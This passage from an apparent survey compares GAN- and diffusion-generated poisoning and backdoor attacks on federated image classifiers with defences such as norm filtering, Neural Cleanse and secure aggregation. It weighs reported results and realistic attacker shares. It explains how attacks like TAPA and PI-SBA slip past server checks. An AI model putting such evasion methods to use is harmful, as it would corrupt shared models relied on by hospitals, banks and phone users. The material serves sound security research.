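Many attacks, including PoisonGAN, rely on amplification, and an amplified update tends to produce a model with unusually large parameters. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, use this in a simple defence for electricity networks, where the global model classifies disturbances in the power supply. The server calculates the norm of each client's model, which is the overall size of its parameters:

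$$M_i = \lVert w_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{i,j}^2}$$

It then discards the models with the largest and smallest norms and averages the rest. Zhang and Sikdar discard the model with the smallest norm because it may come from a faulty device or one that has barely trained.

In the earlier example with a single parameter, A returned 1.2, B returned 1.1 and the amplifying attacker C returned −3.0. The norms are 1.2, 1.1 and 3.0, so the server discards B and C and keeps A. This stops the attack but also loses everything B learned about the digits 4 to 6. The rule removes two clients in every round, even when there is no attack. If three attackers amplified their updates, at least one would remain.

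Zhang and Sikdar then designed the Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack (TAPA) to get past their own rule. It generates examples of missing classes as PoisonGAN does, relabels the targeted class and trains a malicious model on the result. During training, it keeps the model's norm close to the attacker's estimate of an honest model's norm.

This works because the norm measures only size, not direction, so two models with the same norm can classify images completely differently. The attacker gives up amplification and relies instead on sending malicious models round after round.

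Zhang and Sikdar report that TAPA succeeded more often than earlier attacks and that its models passed the server's filter more often, especially when the attacker controlled few clients. They describe it as suitable for IID and non-IID data, and found that it preserved accuracy on the other classes even when the data was unbalanced. Skew might make the filter easier to pass, because honest clients' norms are likely to vary more when their data differs. However, TAPA needs the current global model, so it is not a black-box attack.

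### Examining the finished model

A defence that does not examine individual updates does not need to tell honest clients with skewed data from malicious ones. Mei and colleagues tested two such defences against PI-SBA, their backdoor that affects only the classes an attacker chooses.

Neural Cleanse looks for a hidden trigger in the trained model. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. Activation clustering examines the model's internal responses to its training images. Poisoned images may form a separate cluster, because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than their content.

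Mei and colleagues ran each test ten times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the defence detected the backdoor.

| Defence | Dataset | 1 class chosen | 3 classes chosen | 5 classes chosen | Ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | MNIST | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | YouTube faces | 0% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
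| Activation clustering | MNIST | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Activation clustering | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Activation clustering | YouTube faces | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

Both defences caught the ordinary backdoor every time. PI-SBA therefore seems to escape them because its trigger works only on certain classes, not because a GAN generated some of the training images. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images from every class, but no small pattern does this when the attacker has trained the model to ignore the trigger on most classes. The generated images help indirectly by letting an attacker under label skew train for this selectivity.

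Mei and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse could search separately for every pair of source and target classes. With ten classes, this would take 90 searches instead of ten. They also suggest trying to remove a backdoor without first detecting one, which could reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. They suspect removal would work, because they did not design PI-SBA's backdoor to last.

Activation clustering is less practical in federated learning because the defender needs access to the training data, including the poisoned images. Clients keep that data private, and a malicious client has a strong incentive to hide it.

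### Correcting the model with clean data

A server with its own labelled images can train the global model on them to counteract the poison. Psychogyios and colleagues propose this defence against their attacks with generated images of grapevine leaves, using a small set of correctly labelled images from all four classes. Common defences recovered only about 5% of accuracy after an attack that had lowered it by up to 25%. Psychogyios and colleagues report that training on the clean images mitigated both this attack and a targeted one.

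This defence does not need to identify the attackers, so it cannot mistake an unusual honest client for one. All the clients in the experiments had similar data, so the results do not show how well it works under skew. The server also needs clean examples of every class that an attacker might target. Hospitals or banks that use federated learning to keep their data private may not be able to provide these examples. A backdoor might be harder to correct, because the server's images do not contain the trigger and so do not directly teach the model to ignore it.

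### Defences that generate their own data

A server without clean images could try to generate them. It has the global model, so it can train a generator against that model, as Hitaj and colleagues did from a client's position. It can then test every client's model on the generated images and leave out the models that perform badly.

Such a test would probably detect a client that has learned to classify 2s as 7s, because its model would fail on the generated 2s. But an honest client that trains only on 7s, 8s and 9s may also return a model that is bad at recognising 2s. The server could test each client only on the classes that client holds, but the server does not normally know which these are, and a malicious client could lie about them. The generated images are also only as reliable as the global model. If the attackers have already trained that model to classify some 7s as 2s, the server's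 generator may learn the same mistake.

When all the training data is in one place, the defender can clean the images directly. PUREVQ-GAN does this by rebuilding each image from a limited set of learned features, which removes fine details such as hidden perturbations. It uses a GAN's discriminator to keep the result realistic. This method suits poison that consists of small changes to ordinary images. It is unlikely to help against a realistic generated image with a wrong label, because the rebuilt image would still have that label. In federated learning, the server has no images to clean, and a malicious client could skip the cleaning.

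### What secure aggregation hides

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. Each client adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2, and their masks are 7, −4 and −3. The server receives 8.2, −2.9 and −2.8. The sum is 2.5, as it would be without the masks, but the server can't tell from these three numbers that C's real value was unusual.

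Mei and colleagues point out that this prevents a defender from examining the clients' updates. A defence that compares clients therefore fails for a reason unrelated to skew.

| Defence | What the server must see | Works with ordinary secure aggregation? | Relies on honest clients being alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, UMAP, Krum, FLAME | Each client's update | No | Yes |
| LASA | Each client's update, layer by layer | No | Less than the others |
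| Limit on norms | The size of each client's model | No | Yes, in size |
| MCD | Each client's models over many rounds, and a trusted client | No | Partly |
| Tests on generated images | Each client's model | No | Yes |
| Activation clustering | The clients' training images | No, the images stay private | No |
| Neural Cleanse | The finished model and some clean images | Yes | No |
| Training on clean data | The global model and clean images of every class | Yes | No |

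A server with test data can still monitor the global model's accuracy. This would reveal an attack that lowers accuracy a lot, but it might miss a backdoor or VagueGAN on easy images. In tests on Fashion-MNIST with IID data, VagueGAN caused smaller swings in accuracy from round to round than the other attacks.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update so that the server can't use it to infer information about the client's data. Operators therefore have to choose between using secure aggregation and inspecting each update for poison.

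## Comparing the reported success rates

The attack success rates of PoiCGAN (84%) and PI-SBA (75%) are not directly comparable, because PoiCGAN's attacker controlled 40% of the clients and PI-SBA's controlled 10%. The table lists the main experiments with their conditions and results. "Black-box in part" means the attacker makes the poison without using the victim model but still receives that model as a client.

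| Experiment | Aim | Dataset | Access to the victim | Data split | Malicious share | Amplification | Headline result | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pGAN | Lower accuracy | MNIST, 3s and 5s | Surrogate with the victim's layers | One pooled dataset | 40% of samples | Not applicable | Error up from 2.5% to over 12% | Neither |
| DeepPoison | Misclassify images with hidden features | Faces | The victim's own feature extractor | One pooled dataset | 7% of samples | Not applicable | ASR 91.7% | Neither |
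| ShortcutGen | Lower accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Surrogate with a different architecture | One pooled dataset | All samples | Not applicable | Accuracy down to 6–11% | Black-box |
| Mislabelled GAN images, Mapakshi and colleagues | Lower accuracy | MNIST | Receives the global model | Seven digits per client | 25% of clients | None described | Accuracy down 2.8 points | Non-IID |
| Older backdoors with PI-SBA's generated data | Backdoor | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Trains against the global model | Extreme label skew | 10% of clients | 3 by default | ASR up 20–60 points | Non-IID |
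| PI-SBA, three chosen classes | Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Trains against the global model | Index 0.6 | 10% of clients | 3 | ASR 75% | Non-IID |
| Fake leaves, Psychogyios and colleagues | Misclassify one class | Grapevine leaves | Cannot read the clients' models | Similar data on every client | 30% of clients | None | Diseased leaves classified as healthy up from 2.5% to 58% | Black-box |
| PoiCGAN | Misclassify one class | Three industrial datasets | Receives the global model | Not stated | 40% of clients | None | ASR 84.0% | Black-box in part |
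| VagueGAN | Lower accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Receives the global model | Non-IID | 30% of clients | None | Accuracy down 5.8 points | Non-IID, and black-box in part |
| PCDM (a diffusion model) | Lower accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Receives the global model | Non-IID, α = 0.5 | 30% of clients | None | Accuracy down 7.3 points | Non-IID, and black-box in part |

No experiment in the table fully meets both conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues came closer with an attack that flips labels and does not use a GAN. They tested it on FEMNIST, which researchers normally divide by writer. The attacker could see neither the global model nor its outputs and chose the false labels with a surrogate model. The attack did less damage when the surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's.

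The headline results cannot be used to rank the attacks, mainly because they measure different things. PoiCGAN was designed to preserve main task accuracy and VagueGAN to lower it, yet PoiCGAN reduced it by 8.9 points on average, more than VagueGAN did on CIFAR-10. Even results on the same measure can be hard to compare when the attackers worked under different conditions. DeepPoison has a higher ASR than PI-SBA, but its attacker had the victim's feature extractor and could poison a single pooled dataset, while PI-SBA's attacker had no data for some classes and honest clients counteracted its attack.

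The share of malicious clients alone can change a result several-fold. On non-IID CIFAR-10, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 5% of clients were malicious, 3.0 at 10%, 4.1 at 20% and 5.8 at 30%. VagueGAN's headline result would be about half as large at 10%, the share used in PI-SBA.

This problem affects research on poisoning in general. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that researchers usually evaluate attacks and defences in isolation, with inconsistent settings. They built a benchmark that runs 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions, but none of the attacks uses a GAN.

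### How often an attacker takes part

If a server picks $n$ of $N$ clients at random and $m$ of the $N$ are malicious, the chance of a round with no attacker is

$$P(\text{no attacker}) = \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The table applies this to the federated experiments and, for comparison, to a very large system in which the server picks 50 phones per round.

| System | Clients | Malicious | Picked per round | Rounds with no attacker |
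|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SBA, as tested | 100 | 10 | 10 | None, by rule |
| PI-SBA, with random selection | 100 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| VagueGAN, 30% malicious | 60 | 18 | 10 | 2% |
| VagueGAN, 5% malicious | 60 | 3 | 10 | 57% |
| PCDM, 30% malicious | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.03% |
| PoiCGAN | 20 | 8 | 10 | 0.04% |
| Phones, 0.1% malicious | Millions | 0.1% | 50 | 95% |
| Phones, 0.01% malicious | Millions | 0.01% | 50 | 99.5% |

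Mei and colleagues guaranteed PI-SBA at least one attacker in every round. With random selection, a third of the rounds would have no attacker, so the honest clients could weaken the backdoor and the generator would miss those versions of the global model. The guarantee also raises the average number of attackers per round from 1 to 1.5 if the server repeats the draw until it includes an attacker, so PI-SBA's 10% share works more like 15%. Mei and colleagues did not test the attack without the guarantee, so the guarantee's effect on the ASR is unknown.

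VagueGAN had no such guarantee, but with 18 malicious clients out of 60 (a 30% share), about 63% of rounds would include more than two of them. Sun and colleagues observed that accuracy generally fell after any such round and recovered over the next few, so at this share the model would have little time to recover. At a 5% share, there are only three attackers, and the server should pick all three in the same round less than once, on average, in the 200 rounds of training. Accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 still fell by 1.7 points at that share, so one or two attackers per round must also do some damage.

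### The attacks used for comparison

VagueGAN may look strong because it was compared with a weak label-flipping attack, which changed only one class by relabelling 6s as 0s. Even if that attack made the model misclassify every image of one class in a ten-class dataset, it would directly lower overall accuracy by at most ten points, or by about seven on non-IID CIFAR-10, where the clean model was only 73.6% accurate. VagueGAN can lower accuracy further because it degrades every class a malicious client holds.

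The attacks also poisoned different amounts of data. VagueGAN replaced all of a malicious client's images, while flipping the labels of one class in ten affected about a tenth of them. The next table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy on non-IID data when 30% of clients were malicious.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 2.9 points | 4.8 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
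| Label flipping with PoisonGAN's images | 3.2 | 5.0 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Heavy random noise | 1.9 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| VagueGAN | 3.2 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 23.2 |

On CIFAR-10, label flipping did 83% as much damage as VagueGAN with about a tenth as much poisoned data. Besides having less poisoned data, label flipping is at a disadvantage under label skew, because a malicious client with no examples of the class it is supposed to relabel can't carry out the attack, while VagueGAN can use whatever classes the client has.

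Sun and colleagues label the flipping attack "x10" for the two datasets with 100 classes, presumably because it changed ten classes. If so, its direct effect could be at most about five points on CIFAR-100 and four on Mini-ImageNet. The drops were more than twice that, so the false labels must also have harmed other classes. The limit on direct damage therefore explains only part of VagueGAN's advantage.

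The second row of the table comes closest to isolating the effect of adding generated images to label flipping. Adding PoisonGAN's images lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 to 1.4 points, except on CIFAR-100 with IID data, where it slightly reduced the damage. The test does not measure how much the images would help an attacker who has no examples of a class, the situation PoisonGAN was meant for.

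A fairer baseline for VagueGAN would be an attack that flips the labels of every class. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed one that changes each label either by a fixed rule or to the class that is least likely according to a surrogate model. They also gave malicious clients far more data than honest ones, because a server cannot verify how much data a client has. On CIFAR-10, for example, they used 50,000 poisoned samples, while an average honest client had about 50 images. The VagueGAN, PCDM and PoiCGAN papers do not compare their attacks with this one. In MNIST experiments by Mapakshi and colleagues, flipping labels on real images did more than twice as much damage to a convolutional network as using mislabelled GAN images.

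Liu and colleagues report that the three attacks they compared with PoiCGAN lowered main task accuracy by more than 20 points on average. One of the three was the label-flipping attack by Tolpegin and colleagues, which changes the labels of one class. In its original CIFAR-10 test, also with 40% of participants malicious, it lowered overall accuracy by only 3.9 points. The rival attacks may have done more harm in the PoiCGAN comparison because Liu and colleagues had malicious clients train only on poisoned samples. In the original label-flipping attack, malicious clients also trained on their correctly labelled images of other classes. If the rival attacks were run without that clean data, the comparison exaggerates PoiCGAN's advantage in preserving accuracy.

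PI-SBA has the best-designed comparison, because Mei and colleagues ran the same backdoors with and without the generated data. But they did not test whether the attackers could have pooled their real data instead. Ten malicious clients with four random classes each would usually have real images of every class between them, so they would have little need for a generator.

### Malicious shares in deployed systems

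Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers could not control 10% to 40% of the phones in a system. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them. They set the limit at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

Their argument is partly about cost. At their price of about $25 for a basic phone, buying 0.1% of a billion devices would cost $25 million and buying 30% would cost $7.5 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hacked phones, but would have to hide it from security software and keep engineers working to follow changes in the app. The same access would allow bank fraud, ransomware or password theft, which pay better than lowering a keyboard's accuracy. An insider who could reach more than 10% of devices through the app itself could probably also control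 the server, and would not need to poison from the clients' side.

Nobody has tested the GAN attacks at shares as low as 0.1%. If VagueGAN's damage shrank in proportion to the share, its 1.7-point effect on non-IID CIFAR-10 at 5% would fall to about 0.03 points at 0.1%, and its 5.6-point effect on Mini-ImageNet would fall to about 0.1 points. The real relationship may not be proportional, but neither of these estimated effects would be noticeable.

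The estimates have weaknesses. They come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems. The estimates also assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. Attackers who can simulate thousands of phones on one computer do not have to buy them, and Zhu and colleagues' attack used fake clients to raise the attacker's share from 40% to 80%. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

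The paper's own results give mixed support to the claim that plain averaging is "highly robust". On FEMNIST, its introduction reports that accuracy fell by 2 points with data poisoning by 0.1% of clients and by 10 points with model poisoning by 0.01%, but the detailed results show drops of about 5 and 2 points for the same attacks. A 10-point loss caused by one client in 10,000 would be serious. The evidence of robustness is stronger for servers that limit the size of each update, where neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point at these shares of clients. Capping the amount of data each client can contribute also made data poisoning nearly harmless, but it would not affect VagueGAN, which uses no more images than the client already had.

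The study covers only attacks on overall accuracy. It is therefore relevant to VagueGAN and PCDM, but provides little evidence about whether a small share of clients could plant a backdoor like PI-SBA's or make the model confuse two classes.

Later studies have not consistently used lower shares of malicious clients. Liu and colleagues, who cite the study for a point about avoiding detection, used 40%. Sun and colleagues tested PCDM in 2026 with shares of 5% to 30%, and Dao and colleagues used 10% in their 2025 benchmark of backdoors. High shares can help test how much a defence can withstand, but they do not show how likely an attack is to succeed in practice.

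The argument about phones does not apply to a group of hospitals or banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say such groups have two to 100 members, all of which normally take part in every round. In a group of ten, one dishonest member makes up 10% of the participants. Contracts, professional security staff and the threat of prosecution protect these systems, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that an outsider could control a member for long enough to poison the model. They also found that data poisoning by a member's customers or patients had no effect, even with plain averaging. They leave open the case where the poison has correct labels, as VagueGAN's does.

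PI-SBA assumes the attacker is a company that wants to harm its competitors, so it does not have to break into anything, though it risks being caught breaking a contract. One such company is plausible, but the experiments had ten malicious clients out of 100. They also mix two settings, since the clients have large datasets, as organisations would, but the server picks only a tenth of the clients per round, as it would with phones. PoiCGAN's 40% share of malicious clients would require eight out of 20 manufacturers to cheat together.

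### What the generator needs

A client may have too little data of its own to train a good generator. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so an even split would give each of VagueGAN's 60 clients about 833 images, or eight per class, and each of PCDM's 100 clients five per class. An average phone in Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments had only 50 images, which would also be about five per class.

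Having so little data matters less to an attacker who wants bad images. When Sun and colleagues replaced PCDM with an ordinary diffusion model, the images did little damage on simpler datasets but some on CIFAR-100. They attribute that damage to the shortage of local data, which left the diffusion model unable to produce good images. Some of the 18-point drop that VagueGAN caused on CIFAR-100 may also be due to a shortage of data rather than to its designers' changes to the GAN. A shortage would be a bigger problem for PoiCGAN and PI-SBA, because their images have to resemble a particular class, though PI-SBA can partly make up for it by learning from the global model.

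The attacks also need different amounts of computation. VagueGAN trains its generator only once, which takes a few minutes and about 3 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. A phone would take much longer, but the attacker can generate the images on another computer and copy them over. PI-SBA has to train its generator each time a malicious client receives the model, using 1,000 steps of 128 images, or 128,000 images in total. An honest client with 1,000 images makes two passes through them, so PI-SBA's generator processes 64 times as many images in the same round. A hospital or bank could manage this, but a phone working alone would probably miss the server's deadline.

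Larger images make the generator's task harder. VagueGAN uses a mostly fully connected network, which must output 784 values for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. PoiCGAN made images of 128 by 128 pixels, but only for datasets with four or six classes. PI-SBA would also have trouble with many classes, because it rewards the generator for spreading each batch evenly across them. If there were 1,000 classes, a batch of 128 images could cover at most 128 of them.

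### Replication and scale

None of the papers behind the federated results reports an independent replication of its main result. The PCDM paper's figures for VagueGAN are not independent, because they come from mostly the same team and may be reused. Nowroozi and colleagues, a separate team, tested VagueGAN on network data but did not check the original results on images. PoisonGAN has had more outside attention. Mei and colleagues compared its images with their own, and Sun and colleagues used a mild version of it, but both teams were presenting a rival attack. Mapakshi and colleagues had no GAN attack of their own to promote, and they found the one they tested surprisingly weak.

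The victim models are small by current standards. VagueGAN's victims had two to six convolutional layers, PI-SBA's victim was AlexNet, a 2012 design, and the largest victim in the PoiCGAN and PCDM experiments was ResNet-34. These papers report no tests on large pretrained models. Pretraining could matter a great deal, because in experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues it made some poison for centrally trained models much less effective.

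The papers also document no use of GAN-generated poison against a deployed system. PCDM's vehicle photographs come from real cameras, but the clients and the attack were simulated. The deployed systems Zhang and colleagues list are Gboard's word and emoji predictions, Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank. These systems work with text, speech and financial records, while every experiment in the main table used images. Liu and colleagues leave attacks on text and audio to future work.
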